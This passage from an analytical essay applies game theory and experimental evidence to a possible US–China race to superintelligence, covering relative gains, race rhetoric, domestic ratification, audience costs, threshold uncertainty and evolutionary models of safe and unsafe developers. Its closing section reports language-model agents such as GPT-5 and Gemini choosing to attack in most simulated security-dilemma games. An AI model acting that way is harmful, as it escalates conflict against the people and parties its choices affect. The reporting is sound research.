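Both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race as long as k is below 1, so an agreement is still worth having. But they can't rely on fear of disaster to make one of them give way.

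If only one state has a k above 0.38, it will defect whatever its rival does. The rival, still playing Chicken, will give way, and the hostile state will get 4.1 in material terms instead of 3.6. A government can therefore gain by seeming more hostile than it is, but if both really are that hostile, each ends up with −4. A little goodwill would turn the game into Harmony, since each state would need to add only just over a ninth of its rival's payoff to its own.

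At k = 0.5, the formula makes a disaster that is a loss of 4 for each state feel like a loss of only 2, because the rival suffers too. That is hard to believe of a disaster that might kill everyone. If P stays at −4 and the other payoffs change as before, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma only when k is above 0.76. Roussel and colleagues avoid the problem by including hostility in the winner's advantage, W. Greater hostility then makes losing the race worse without making a catastrophe more tolerable.

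Ideology can also lower S alone. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat was worse than risking nuclear war. In the Chicken example, a government that valued submission below −4, instead of at the listed −0.9, would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma even if it had no wish to see its rival suffer.

The running example (T = 7.6, R = 3.2, P = 2.4, S = 1.2) is a Prisoner's Dilemma for any k below 1, but cooperation requires more patience as k rises. The minimum discount factor is 0.85 at k = 0, 0.93 at k = 0.5 and 0.97 at k = 0.8.

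### Where the concern with relative gains comes from

Political scientists argued in the 1980s and 1990s about whether relative gains prevent states from cooperating. In 1991 Robert Powell showed that a state could behave as if it cared about relative gains while caring only about its own payoff. In his model, a state that gains less from cooperation becomes relatively weaker, and the stronger state may then attack it. Fear of attack rules out cooperation if the stronger state would gain more from war than it would lose. If war would do too much damage to be worth fighting, the same two states can cooperate, although their preferences have not changed.

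For AI, this makes the decisive strategic advantage central, because whoever had it could attack with little loss. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, the United States and China have less reason to worry about which of them gains more from an agreement. Better-protected deterrents could make cooperation easier, but they would do little to make a government cooperate if it simply wanted its rival to fail.

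Duncan Snidal, also writing in 1991, argued that relative gains are a serious obstacle mainly when there are only two states and both care about them intensely. If a government has a total k of 0.9, its weight on a single rival is far above the 0.38 threshold, but dividing that total equally among three rivals puts only 0.3 on each. Most AI models assume two players, which is the worst case for relative gains, so Snidal's argument is not very reassuring here.

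Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use a similar term in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They define a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the rivalry coefficient. They conclude that two rivals will cut alignment, the effort to make AI pursue its developers' intentions, to the lowest viable level, and they describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The security formula doesn't quite support that description. Suppose racing gives a country a capability of 2 and pausing gives it 1. At ψ = 0.5, the payoffs are T = 1.5, P = 1, R = 0.5 and S = 0, which is Deadlock. The formula alone produces a Prisoner's Dilemma only when ψ is above 1. Below that, a Prisoner's Dilemma requires the payoffs to include the danger of misaligned AI, which the formula omits. Under this formula, the countries would race even without rivalry (ψ = 0), because racing adds 1 to a country's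 payoff whatever its rival does.

### Talk of an arms race

At k = 1 the game is zero-sum, so no agreement can leave both states better off than a race. A less hostile government will act as if it were in this game if it believes that it is.

People were describing AI development as a race well before the current generation of AI. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They suggested that the description itself might encourage developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely.

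Race talk could undermine cooperation in two ways. It could persuade a government that only relative position matters, which raises k, or that its rival will race regardless, which lowers the probability it assigns to cooperation. The second effect is enough to prevent cooperation in a Stag Hunt, even between two states with no hostility, though it changes nothing in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's corrected Stag Hunt, a state needs to be at least 11% confident that its rival will hold back. At k = 0.5 it needs to be at least 33% confident, so the two effects would reinforce each other.

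The best evidence that the language matters comes from arguments over domestic regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) documents how American officials and companies present safety rules as helping China. OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google told the government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters said that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The moratorium never became law, so the argument was only partly persuasive.

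Abiri also thinks the argument fails on its own terms, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gives up safety oversight for speed may gain a lead that lasts only months. In the models, a shorter lead means a lower T.

The evidence from China is less clear. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found no support for it in China's public rhetoric or the available evidence on its investment. If American race talk reliably provoked racing, several years of it should have had a more visible effect on Beijing. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.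 That is one company's plan, though the government could be racing in secret.

American behaviour doesn't fit a zero-sum reading very well either. A government that believed every Chinese gain was an American loss would not have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, as the administration did, with conditions and despite internal disagreement. The effect of race talk is also hard to isolate, because real competition produces such talk too, and companies that want fewer rules would find reasons to oppose them without it. I think the language probably makes restraint harder to defend in Washington, but there is little evidence that it has changed how much either government values superintelligence.

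### A deal that also has to pass at home

A negotiator who reaches an agreement abroad still has to get it accepted at home. Robert Putnam described this in 1988 as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other at the first level, while at the second each bargains with the legislators, officials and interest groups whose support it needs. A country's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of agreements that would win enough domestic support. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

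In the running example, an agreement is worth 3.2 per period to each state, or 6.4 in total. Suppose the terms can divide this total in any way. A race is worth 2.4 to each government, so neither will accept less, and the American share can be anywhere from 2.4 to 4.0. If the two sides split the gain over racing equally, each gets 3.2.

If the US Senate would reject any treaty worth less than 3.0 to the United States, the range shrinks to between 3.0 and 4.0. Splitting the difference then gives the United States 3.5 and China 2.9. A president with a difficult Senate can therefore get better terms, as Putnam pointed out. But China's worse terms raise its minimum discount factor from 0.85 to 0.90. If the Senate and the Chinese leadership each insisted on 3.3, no deal could satisfy both, even though both negotiators wanted one.

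Putnam also distinguished governments that break their word on purpose from those that cannot win approval for an agreement at home. He called the second case involuntary defection. A rival may be unable to tell which has happened. If it punishes both the same way, an honest president who loses a vote could set off the same race as a dishonest one.

A veto player is anyone whose consent a government needs to change policy. Veto players make an agreement harder to reach, but they should also make it harder to abandon. *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment* (1993), which compares the United States and Japan, argues that domestic constraints can hold leaders to an international commitment even when international circumstances don't. Domestic politics also affects how well other countries can monitor compliance. Under an AI agreement, journalists, courts and congressional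 committees would give China information about American laboratories, and the United States could not expect comparable information in return.

In the United States, a president faces stronger constraints on joining a treaty than on leaving one. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. American institutions could therefore block a good AI agreement but do little to protect one that the country had joined. A law that put the agreement's limits into domestic regulation would be harder for a president to undo alone, though Congress would have to pass it first.

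### Punishment by a domestic audience

In 1994 Fearon proposed that leaders who make a public threat and then back down suffer political damage at home, which he called an audience cost. The risk of this damage makes the threat more credible, since a leader who did not mean it would be less willing to make it. Michael Tomz tested the public's reaction in a survey experiment published in 2007. Americans read about a president who either stayed out of a foreign conflict or threatened to intervene and then did not. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

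The same mechanism could help enforce an agreement, even though an agreement is a promise rather than a threat. If a leader who broke the AI agreement first faced a domestic political penalty of 1.2, the temptation payoff T would fall from 7.6 to 6.4, and the running example's patience threshold would drop from 0.85 to 0.80. A penalty above 4.4 would turn the game into a Stag Hunt even if it were played only once.

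Audience costs deter cheating only if the audience finds out about the breach and objects to it. Voters might never hear of a secret training run, or might approve of a president who had outwitted China. They might also punish a leader for being cheated. If a leader whose rival cheated lost another 3 units of payoff at home, the trust needed in the running example at δ = 0.9 would rise from 30% to 60%. Audience costs therefore favour an agreement unless the public dislikes looking naive more than it dislikes broken promises, in which case they work against it.

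Fearon expected democracies to have higher audience costs, but many autocrats also face a domestic audience. This helps them signal resolve only if some group is able and willing to remove the leader, the group regards breaking a public commitment as worse than never having made it, and foreigners can see that the leader is vulnerable. Soviet officials met the first condition in 1964, when they removed Nikita Khrushchev after securing the support of the KGB, which he did not control. In data on military disputes, most kinds of autocracy seem to signal their resolve about as well as democracies do. The main exceptions are personalist regimes, whose leaders can monitor and punish potential rivals, along with some monarchies and unstable governments.

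China is hard to classify because it has a large ruling party with its own institutions, but Xi Jinping has removed many of the checks on his personal power. The less he depends on others, the less he would lose by breaking his public promises about AI.

### Leaders who leave office

A leader who expects to leave office soon has less reason to protect an agreement's future benefits. If the leader cares only about payoffs while in office, a yearly chance h of leaving lowers a discount factor of 0.95 to 0.95(1 − h), just as an equal chance of the race ending would.

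| Chance of leaving each year | Effective discount factor | Stable in the running example? | Stable if the first breach ends the regime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| 15% | 0.81 | no | yes |
| 25% | 0.71 | no | yes |

The last column uses the lower threshold of 0.6, which applies when a cheater immediately loses its share of the regime's benefits. An agreement with this feature can survive considerable political turnover. An agreement without it would need leaders who expected to stay in office for about nine years.

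The table overstates the problem for leaders who care about their party, their country or their place in history, and understates it for a president in a final term, who knows exactly when the game ends. The lack of a term limit should make Xi more patient than an American president, even if he has fewer domestic constraints.

Leadership turnover can also make punishment more flexible. After a breach, a rival could refuse to deal with the leader responsible and resume cooperation with the next one, rather than race forever. Voters who valued the agreement would then have a reason to remove the leader who broke it. This strategy should work best against democracies, where replacing a leader is easy. It works better for trade than for AI, because a new leader would inherit whatever AI systems the old one had built in secret.

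### Which regimes cooperate

The United States is a democracy and China is an autocracy, and Leeds's *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999) found that such mixed pairs cooperated less readily than two democracies or two autocracies, using data on pairs of states from the 1950s to the 1970s. The paper argued that leaders under different institutions differ in how credibly they can commit to a policy and how easily they can bear its failure. A democratic leader suffers politically at home when a foreign partner lets them down, so an autocrat who can change course freely is a risky partner.

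Later work distinguished between types of autocracy. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) argued that cooperation depends on whether leaders are accountable, constrained in changing policy, and open to outside observation. Using computer-coded news reports of how states treated each other between 1990 and 2004, they found that single-party regimes, which tend to have more of these features, cooperated more than personalist ones.

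Chyzh (2014) studied both whether governments sign agreements and whether they comply with them. The only autocracies that differed much from democracies were personalist regimes built around a party, whose leaders she calls bosses. Bosses were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply with them. Governments of every type were also more likely to sign with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply afterwards. If China now resembles this type, it might be easy to get Beijing to sign an agreement, but the signature would be weak evidence of whether either side would comply.

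*Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) found that states become more likely to conclude trade agreements as they become more democratic. Bochtler examined who co-sponsored 14,995 draft resolutions at the UN General Assembly and found that democracies tended to work with each other, while autocracies cooperated less overall. The pattern may be weakening, though. Stockholm University's project *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Cooperation* notes that several democracies have recently reduced their support for international organizations while autocracies have increased theirs.

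I put only modest weight on these results for AI. Even a large average effect would be based mostly on trade deals, diplomatic gestures and UN votes, where states can survive a betrayal. States also choose their partners, so two democracies may cooperate because they are already allies, not because of their institutions. The findings are more useful as a warning about where an agreement between the United States and China would be weak. The United States would have trouble ratifying it, and China would have trouble showing that any domestic constraint would hold its leader to it.

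### Companies and voters

AI companies are unusual domestic players because governments depend on them for information about the technology. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies' lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. In the running example, companies could turn a government's Prisoner's Dilemma into Deadlock by inflating the government's estimate of its own project's value by only about 20%.

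Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules and compulsory insurance to make companies pay for more of the harm their AI causes. Such rules could also help diplomacy, because an American company that already had to meet expensive safety standards would have a reason to want its Chinese competitors to meet them too, and might lobby for an agreement.

American voters seem to favour restraint. In polling that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll to support the finding. In 2023, about 60% supported a six-month pause.

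These questions don't describe the choice a president would face. Respondents could support a worldwide halt but oppose an American halt while China continued, or an agreement that China might be breaking. The polls show that many voters prefer R to P, but give little evidence of how they would react to S. That reaction determines whether public opinion would help a president sign an agreement or make the risk of being cheated politically unacceptable.

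Few polls have asked people in China about an AI agreement, but general surveys suggest that the Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the Chinese population. Public opinion also matters less directly in China, because the audience that could punish a leader is inside the Communist Party.

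Public support for an agreement may depend as much on which leader proposes it as on its terms. Voters tend to trust a hawk who makes peace with a rival, because they assume that a leader so reluctant to cooperate must have found a good reason. A dove is more willing to negotiate but has more trouble convincing the public that the deal isn't a concession. If a president who has promised never to slow AI development came to want an agreement to slow it, he could therefore be unusually well placed to win public support for it.

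## Laboratory experiments with people

Under the folk theorem, patient players can reach almost any outcome, so theory alone can't show whether they will cooperate. Economists have paid thousands of people to play repeated games and recorded which outcomes they reached.

### A long future is not enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey published in the Journal of Economic Literature in 2018. The data cover 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and game lengths. Participants play a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, and after each round a computer ends the game with a fixed probability. The chance of another round therefore serves as the discount factor, δ. When a game ends, everyone gets a new partner and plays again under the same rules.

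The survey estimates how many people cooperate in the first round of a game where a player gains half of R − P by cheating a cooperator and loses half of R − P by being cheated.

| Chance of another round | Average length of a game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 1.1 rounds | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 2 rounds | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 9.5 rounds | 62% | 69% | 81% |

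The prospect of many more rounds makes people much more cooperative only after they have had some practice. In their first game, it raises cooperation by just 13 percentage points. A race to superintelligence would be the first of its kind for both governments, so the first-game results may be the most relevant. But officials have advisers who can work out the logic in advance, and they can learn from decades of nuclear diplomacy.

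The threshold for grim trigger, (T − R)/(T − P), partly predicts behaviour. By the seventh game, 49% of people cooperate in the first round if the chance of another round is above the threshold, compared with 14% if it is below. So about half defect in the first round even when cooperation is an equilibrium.

Part of the reason is that the threshold ignores S, the payoff from cooperating alone. Two of the experiments in the survey had a 7/8 chance of another round, far above the threshold in both cases, but differed greatly in how much a cheated player lost:

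| | Small loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating a cooperator, as a multiple of R − P | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Loss from being cheated, as a multiple of R − P | 0.33 | 3.5 |
| Minimum chance of another round for cooperation to be stable | 25% | 33% |
| Trust needed to cooperate | 5% | 35% |
| People who cooperated at the start of the seventh game | 86% | 35% at most |

The trust needed is the lowest probability of facing a grim-trigger player, rather than a permanent defector, that makes cooperating worthwhile. The large-loss experiment had only 20 participants, but the pooled data show the same pattern. When the trust needed is above 50%, people cooperate about as rarely as in a single-round game. They cooperate at high rates only when it is far below 50%.

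In the running example (T = 7.6, R = 3.2, P = 2.4, S = 1.2), cooperation becomes stable at a δ of about 0.85, but the trust needed stays above 50% until δ reaches 0.875. At δ = 0.9 it is still 30%, close to the level in the large-loss experiment. If governments behaved like the participants, many agreements that the theory allows would fail.

Trust also depends on how past partners behaved. People are 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner did so, even though they are usually playing someone else.

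Other findings fit the models better. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most of the strategies in 15 of the 17 cases where researchers estimated people's strategies or asked for them, so people do use conditional threats. They take turns less, although turn-taking would give higher payoffs than steady compliance in the running example. Two experiments used payoffs under which turn-taking was stable but mutual cooperation was not, and found only some signs of turn-taking.

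When people know which round is the last, cooperation drops close to zero in that round, as theory predicts. But they often cooperate much more at the start, which contradicts the argument that cooperation should unravel back to the first round. The reputation model of Kreps and colleagues explains this pattern better.

### People forgive what might be a mistake

In theory, false alarms quickly destroy an agreement that relies on grim trigger. People avoid some of this damage by waiting before they punish.

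Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, recruited 384 people at Harvard to play games with a 7/8 chance of another round. In most sessions, a computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of 1/8. Players knew when the computer had reversed their own choice but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. When cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost, behaviour in the last four games was as follows:

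| Chance that the computer reverses a choice | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Errors made people more patient with each other. In games with errors, the most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing, and many participants said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever the payoffs allowed a cooperative equilibrium. FORRT's replication atlas lists one successful repeat of the study, from 2016.

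However, opponents can exploit patience. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that someone who alternates between defecting and cooperating does well against a player who punishes only after two defections in a row. A state could exploit graduated responses in the same way.

Whether both sides see the same evidence could matter more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that alarms seen by only one side are especially harmful. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette tested this kind of problem with 206 people at New York University in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2015; journal version 2019). After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing. Some players saw their partner's actual choices, while others saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time. These signals were shown either to both players or only to the player who received them.

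| What players saw | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | 65% | 46% |
| Shared signals with errors | 73% | 58% |
| Private signals with errors | 61% | 46% |

Private signals did no measurable harm compared with perfect information, although theorists have found that cooperation is very hard to sustain with them. Shared signals produced significantly more cooperation over all rounds than perfect information. Again, this seems to be because people were slower to punish. If everyone had used grim trigger with shared signals, at least one signal would have been wrong in 19% of rounds, and players would have obtained only 37% of the possible gains from cooperation.

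The results depend on the type of evidence. In an earlier experiment with a signal that varied continuously, like a market price, Aoyagi and Fréchette found that cooperation fell as the signal became noisier. The number of players matters too. When people in groups of 6 or 14 changed partners every round and could not see what happened in other pairs, cooperation broke down even where theory allowed it.

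Another experiment in the survey is relevant to whether states would carry out a punishment that hurts both of them. Embrey and colleagues let players discuss their plans before choosing how much effort to put into a joint project. Theory predicted that players would settle for medium effort when it was an option, because they would be too tempted to cancel the punishments needed to enforce high effort. Players rarely settled for medium effort, which suggests that the temptation to forgive may weaken deterrence less than the models imply.

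The temptation to cheat was much weaker in all these games than in the running example. In Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment, cheating gained a player only 0.36 times R − P, compared with 5.5 times in the running example. When Fudenberg and colleagues raised this gain to 2 times R − P, cooperation fell to 32%.

The participants also knew the exact error rate and that a computer made the errors at random. A government that discovered an undeclared training run would have to judge whether its rival had made a mistake or was only claiming to have made one. It could also lose its chance to catch up if it waited for a second violation, whereas a student who waits loses very little.

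### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Mistaken signals leave players unsure what a rival has done. In AI, they are also unsure how far anyone can safely go, because nobody knows at what level of capability a system would escape control. Experiments designed with climate change in mind suggest that this second uncertainty is much more damaging to cooperation.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. They did not mention climate change to the students. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips, with ten available at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each group member 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" took €15 from each member. Before buying, the students proposed a group target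 and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

In one version everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. In another, a spinning wheel picked the number after the students had bought their chips, and any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. The best plan for the group was then for everyone to buy all 20 chips. Suppose each student chooses between buying a fair share (15 chips in the first version, 20 in the second) and buying nothing. The rules then imply these average payoffs in euros, with the nine other students all making the same choice:

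| Number of chips needed | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known to all | 22.75 | 32.50 | 16.00 | 10.75 | Stag Hunt |
| Unknown, from 100 to 200 | 37.00 | 30.00 | 16.00 | 6.00 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

If the threshold is known and the others buy exactly their share, one student who buys no chips causes the catastrophe and loses €15. If the threshold is unknown, one more €1 chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most a percentage point, which is worth at most 15 cents to the buyer. Adding the 5 cents that every chip earns, the chip is worth at most 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the whole group.

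Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss, which in some groups could be anything from €10 to €20.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips pledged per group | Average chips bought per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
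| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

Groups that didn't know the threshold promised slightly more than groups that did, but delivered about half as much. The theory predicted that they would buy nothing. It was right about the outcome but too pessimistic about individuals, many of whom bought all their cheap chips. Two groups knew the threshold and still failed, each because one student bought far fewer chips than promised.

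A little uncertainty is enough to cause this collapse. In a second experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the range of possible thresholds. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report its results:

| Possible thresholds | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
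|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 0% |

The payoffs explain why cooperation fails so suddenly. If the possible thresholds span w chips, an extra chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds its €1 price only if w is below about 16. An extra chip is therefore worth buying when the range is 145 to 155 (w = 10) but not when it is 140 to 160 (w = 20).

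Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning partway through the game could help groups that had started without knowing how much money they needed to prevent a disaster. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in groups of six, and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, each group paid into a fund to prevent a disaster that would take 90% of their remaining money. At first, the amount needed could be anything from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, and many groups still could not rely on it to prevent disaster.

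An AI agreement would probably begin with far more uncertainty than this. Safety tests might show that danger lies somewhere in the next few generations of models, which would be more like the wider warning. Governments would not even know the odds of each possible threshold, and other experiments have found that cooperation suffers particularly badly when those odds are unknown. A precise treaty cap on computing power would not solve the problem, because a government that went 5% over the cap would know it had broken the treaty but could still reasonably expect no catastrophe.

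These results challenge the assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that developers know exactly where the safety threshold lies. But two governments might not fail as often as groups of ten students did. Each student received only a tenth of the group's benefit from an extra chip, whereas each of two equally affected countries would receive half of their joint benefit from extra caution. AI is harder in another respect, because students could partly make up for a selfish member by buying more chips, but a country that holds back cannot cancel the danger from a rival's more advanced system.

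The results also don't show that uncertainty about the size of a catastrophe is harmless. With a known threshold, a student who bought nothing while the others paid their share saved €5.25, but even the smallest possible loss was €10, so avoiding the catastrophe was always worthwhile. Governments disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is worth worrying about, so this kind of uncertainty could change the game they face.

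Warning governments about an uncertain danger may still help. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding an incentive that does not depend on the threshold, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay outside an agreement. They credit such restrictions with enforcing the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

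### From students to governments

These experiments are useful because the researchers could change one condition and keep the rest the same. No two historical arms races differ only in whether the rivals knew the threshold where danger began. The direction of an effect, such as the harm from an unknown threshold, is therefore more likely to apply to governments than the percentage of people who cooperated.

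Most participants were ordinary people playing for around $20 to $35, and it is less clear how much this matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that altruism, patience, intelligence or attitudes to risk affect cooperation in repeated games where cooperation can be an equilibrium. People seem to cooperate mainly because they expect to gain from it. This is some reason to think that officials facing the same incentives would behave similarly, although few of the experiments compared people as different as students and heads of government.

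Experienced officials may differ more from other people when they bargain. *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck et al., 2014) studied 102 policy and business elites, with an average of 21 years' experience, as they played the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The elites rejected low offers more often than students or the general public did. A government might therefore reject an AI agreement it thought unfair, even if the agreement was better for it than a race, whereas most of the models assume that it would accept.

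A more serious limitation is that most of these games reset every round, so cheating can never bring a permanent lead. The computer also ends the game at random, whereas states could end an AI race themselves by racing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to the real problem because the danger in its game accumulates. Players took more risks when they were behind. This fits models in which players who are behind gamble on a last chance to win, and it is evidence against the hope that a clear American lead would by itself make China more cautious.

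## Simulated populations, language models and wargames

Unlike most laboratory games, simulations can let a player build a permanent lead, and they can include hundreds of players or a detailed international crisis. But their designers write more of the rules that produce the result, and several striking findings come from a single rule.

### Developers that copy whoever is winning

Evolutionary game theory assumes that players copy others who are doing well rather than work out their best reply, so a successful strategy spreads through a population. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to study a race to dominate a field of AI.

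Two developers at a time race through W rounds towards a prize B. A safe developer pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, so it finishes first. In each round they also share a profit b in proportion to their speeds. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Inspectors may also catch it in any round, in which case it loses that round's profit.

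Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others play tit-for-tat, starting out safe. In a population of 100, one developer at a time compares its average payoff with another's. If the other earns d more, it copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βd)),

where β is the strength of imitation. With β = 0.1, a developer copies one that earns 10 more 73% of the time. Rare random changes keep bringing back strategies that have died out.

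Suppose the race is short enough for the prize to matter much more than the profits along the way. With s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and no inspections, the formulas give these average payoffs per round, where cooperating means being safe:

| Risk of disaster, p | T | R | P | S | Game | Which behaviour spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121.9 | 51 | 61.6 | 0.6 | Deadlock | unsafe |
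| 60% | 61.0 | 51 | 30.8 | 0.6 | Prisoner's Dilemma | unsafe |
| 70% | 45.7 | 51 | 23.1 | 0.6 | Stag Hunt | unsafe |
| 90% | 15.2 | 51 | 7.7 | 0.6 | Stag Hunt | safe |

Safety spreads when R + S is greater than T + P. In a Stag Hunt, this condition holds exactly when cooperating requires less than 50% confidence that the rival will cooperate. The required confidence is 81% in the third row and 17% in the fourth. Laboratory participants also rarely cooperated when they needed more than 50%, so cooperation fails at about the same threshold under imitation and in human play.

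Han and colleagues divide the levels of risk into three zones. Below a risk of 1 − 1/s, or 33% here, all developers earn more by being unsafe, and unsafe development spreads. Above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, safety is better for everyone and spreads without help. Regulation is useful only between these two thresholds, where developers would earn more if all were safe but imitation leads them to be unsafe. In the low-risk zone, regulation would reduce developers' earnings.

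A one-in-three chance of disaster is very high to call acceptable. The model produces this figure because it counts only the developers' earnings, which a disaster can at worst reduce to zero. If a disaster also cost each developer ten times what it earns when everyone is safe, the low-risk zone would end at about 4%. The case against regulating at low risk is therefore much weaker than it looks when the technology might kill people who never joined the race.

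### Why tit-for-tat fails in this race

Adding tit-for-tat players doesn't make a short race any safer, although tit-for-tat sustains cooperation well in ordinary repeated games. This is because the prize goes to whoever is ahead at the end. An unsafe developer gets ahead in the first round and keeps that lead, even though its tit-for-tat rival matches its speed from the second round on.

If the rival could instead catch up and share the prize, at the same risk of disaster, tit-for-tat would spread whenever the risk was above 33%, and the zone that needs regulation would disappear. The two RAND models of repeated play differ on the same point, with an early lead being permanent in one and soon lost in the other.

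Inspections also do little in a short race. A developer that is caught loses at most 2.4 in that round but keeps its lead, and the prize is worth an average of 150 per round. An AI agreement with excellent monitoring would have the same weakness if a violator could keep what it had built.

When the prize is very distant, inspections can reduce developers' earnings by making safe development spread where unsafe development would earn them more. Suppose the race takes a million rounds and the risk of disaster is 20%. Without inspections, unsafe development spreads and each developer earns about 1.6 per round. If inspectors have an even chance of catching unsafe work in each round, safe development spreads and each developer earns 1 per round, though here too the loss is only to the developers.

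*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can slow down an unsafe rival by also slowing themselves. Punishment can work even if it is very inefficient. In the 60% row of the table, a safe developer that brings both sides to a standstill lowers its own payoff from 0.6 to −1 but cuts its rival's from 61 to 0. If developers can do this, punishers are more likely to replace unsafe developers than the reverse throughout the middle zone.

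But this doesn't last. Once every developer is acting safely, those that never punish do just as well as those that would, so the willingness to punish can fade and unsafe development can return. Members of a treaty that had gone years without a violation might similarly become less willing to enforce it.

Safe developers can also reward each other with extra speed. If each gives up 1.5 units of its own speed to add 3 to a safe rival's, rewarders can displace unsafe developers once the risk is above 44%, instead of 78%. But developers that accept help without giving any do even better, so rewarders remain rare. Han and colleagues find that penalties usually suppress unsafe development more effectively, while rewards do no harm when the risk turns out to be low. They therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

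The approach suits companies better than governments. Companies compete in many fields and can see which methods succeed, but the US and Chinese governments would run the race to superintelligence only once and could not copy the winner of an earlier one. More competitors make the short race more dangerous because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer.

### What language models do in a security dilemma

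*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* replaced simple programmed strategies with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Copies of the same model played each other. In each period, each agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the basic version, two agents played for an unknown number of periods and could not communicate. The other versions added a third agent, told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let them exchange public messages. Each model played each version 20 times. The share of games that ended in war was:

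| Model | Basic version | Third agent | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
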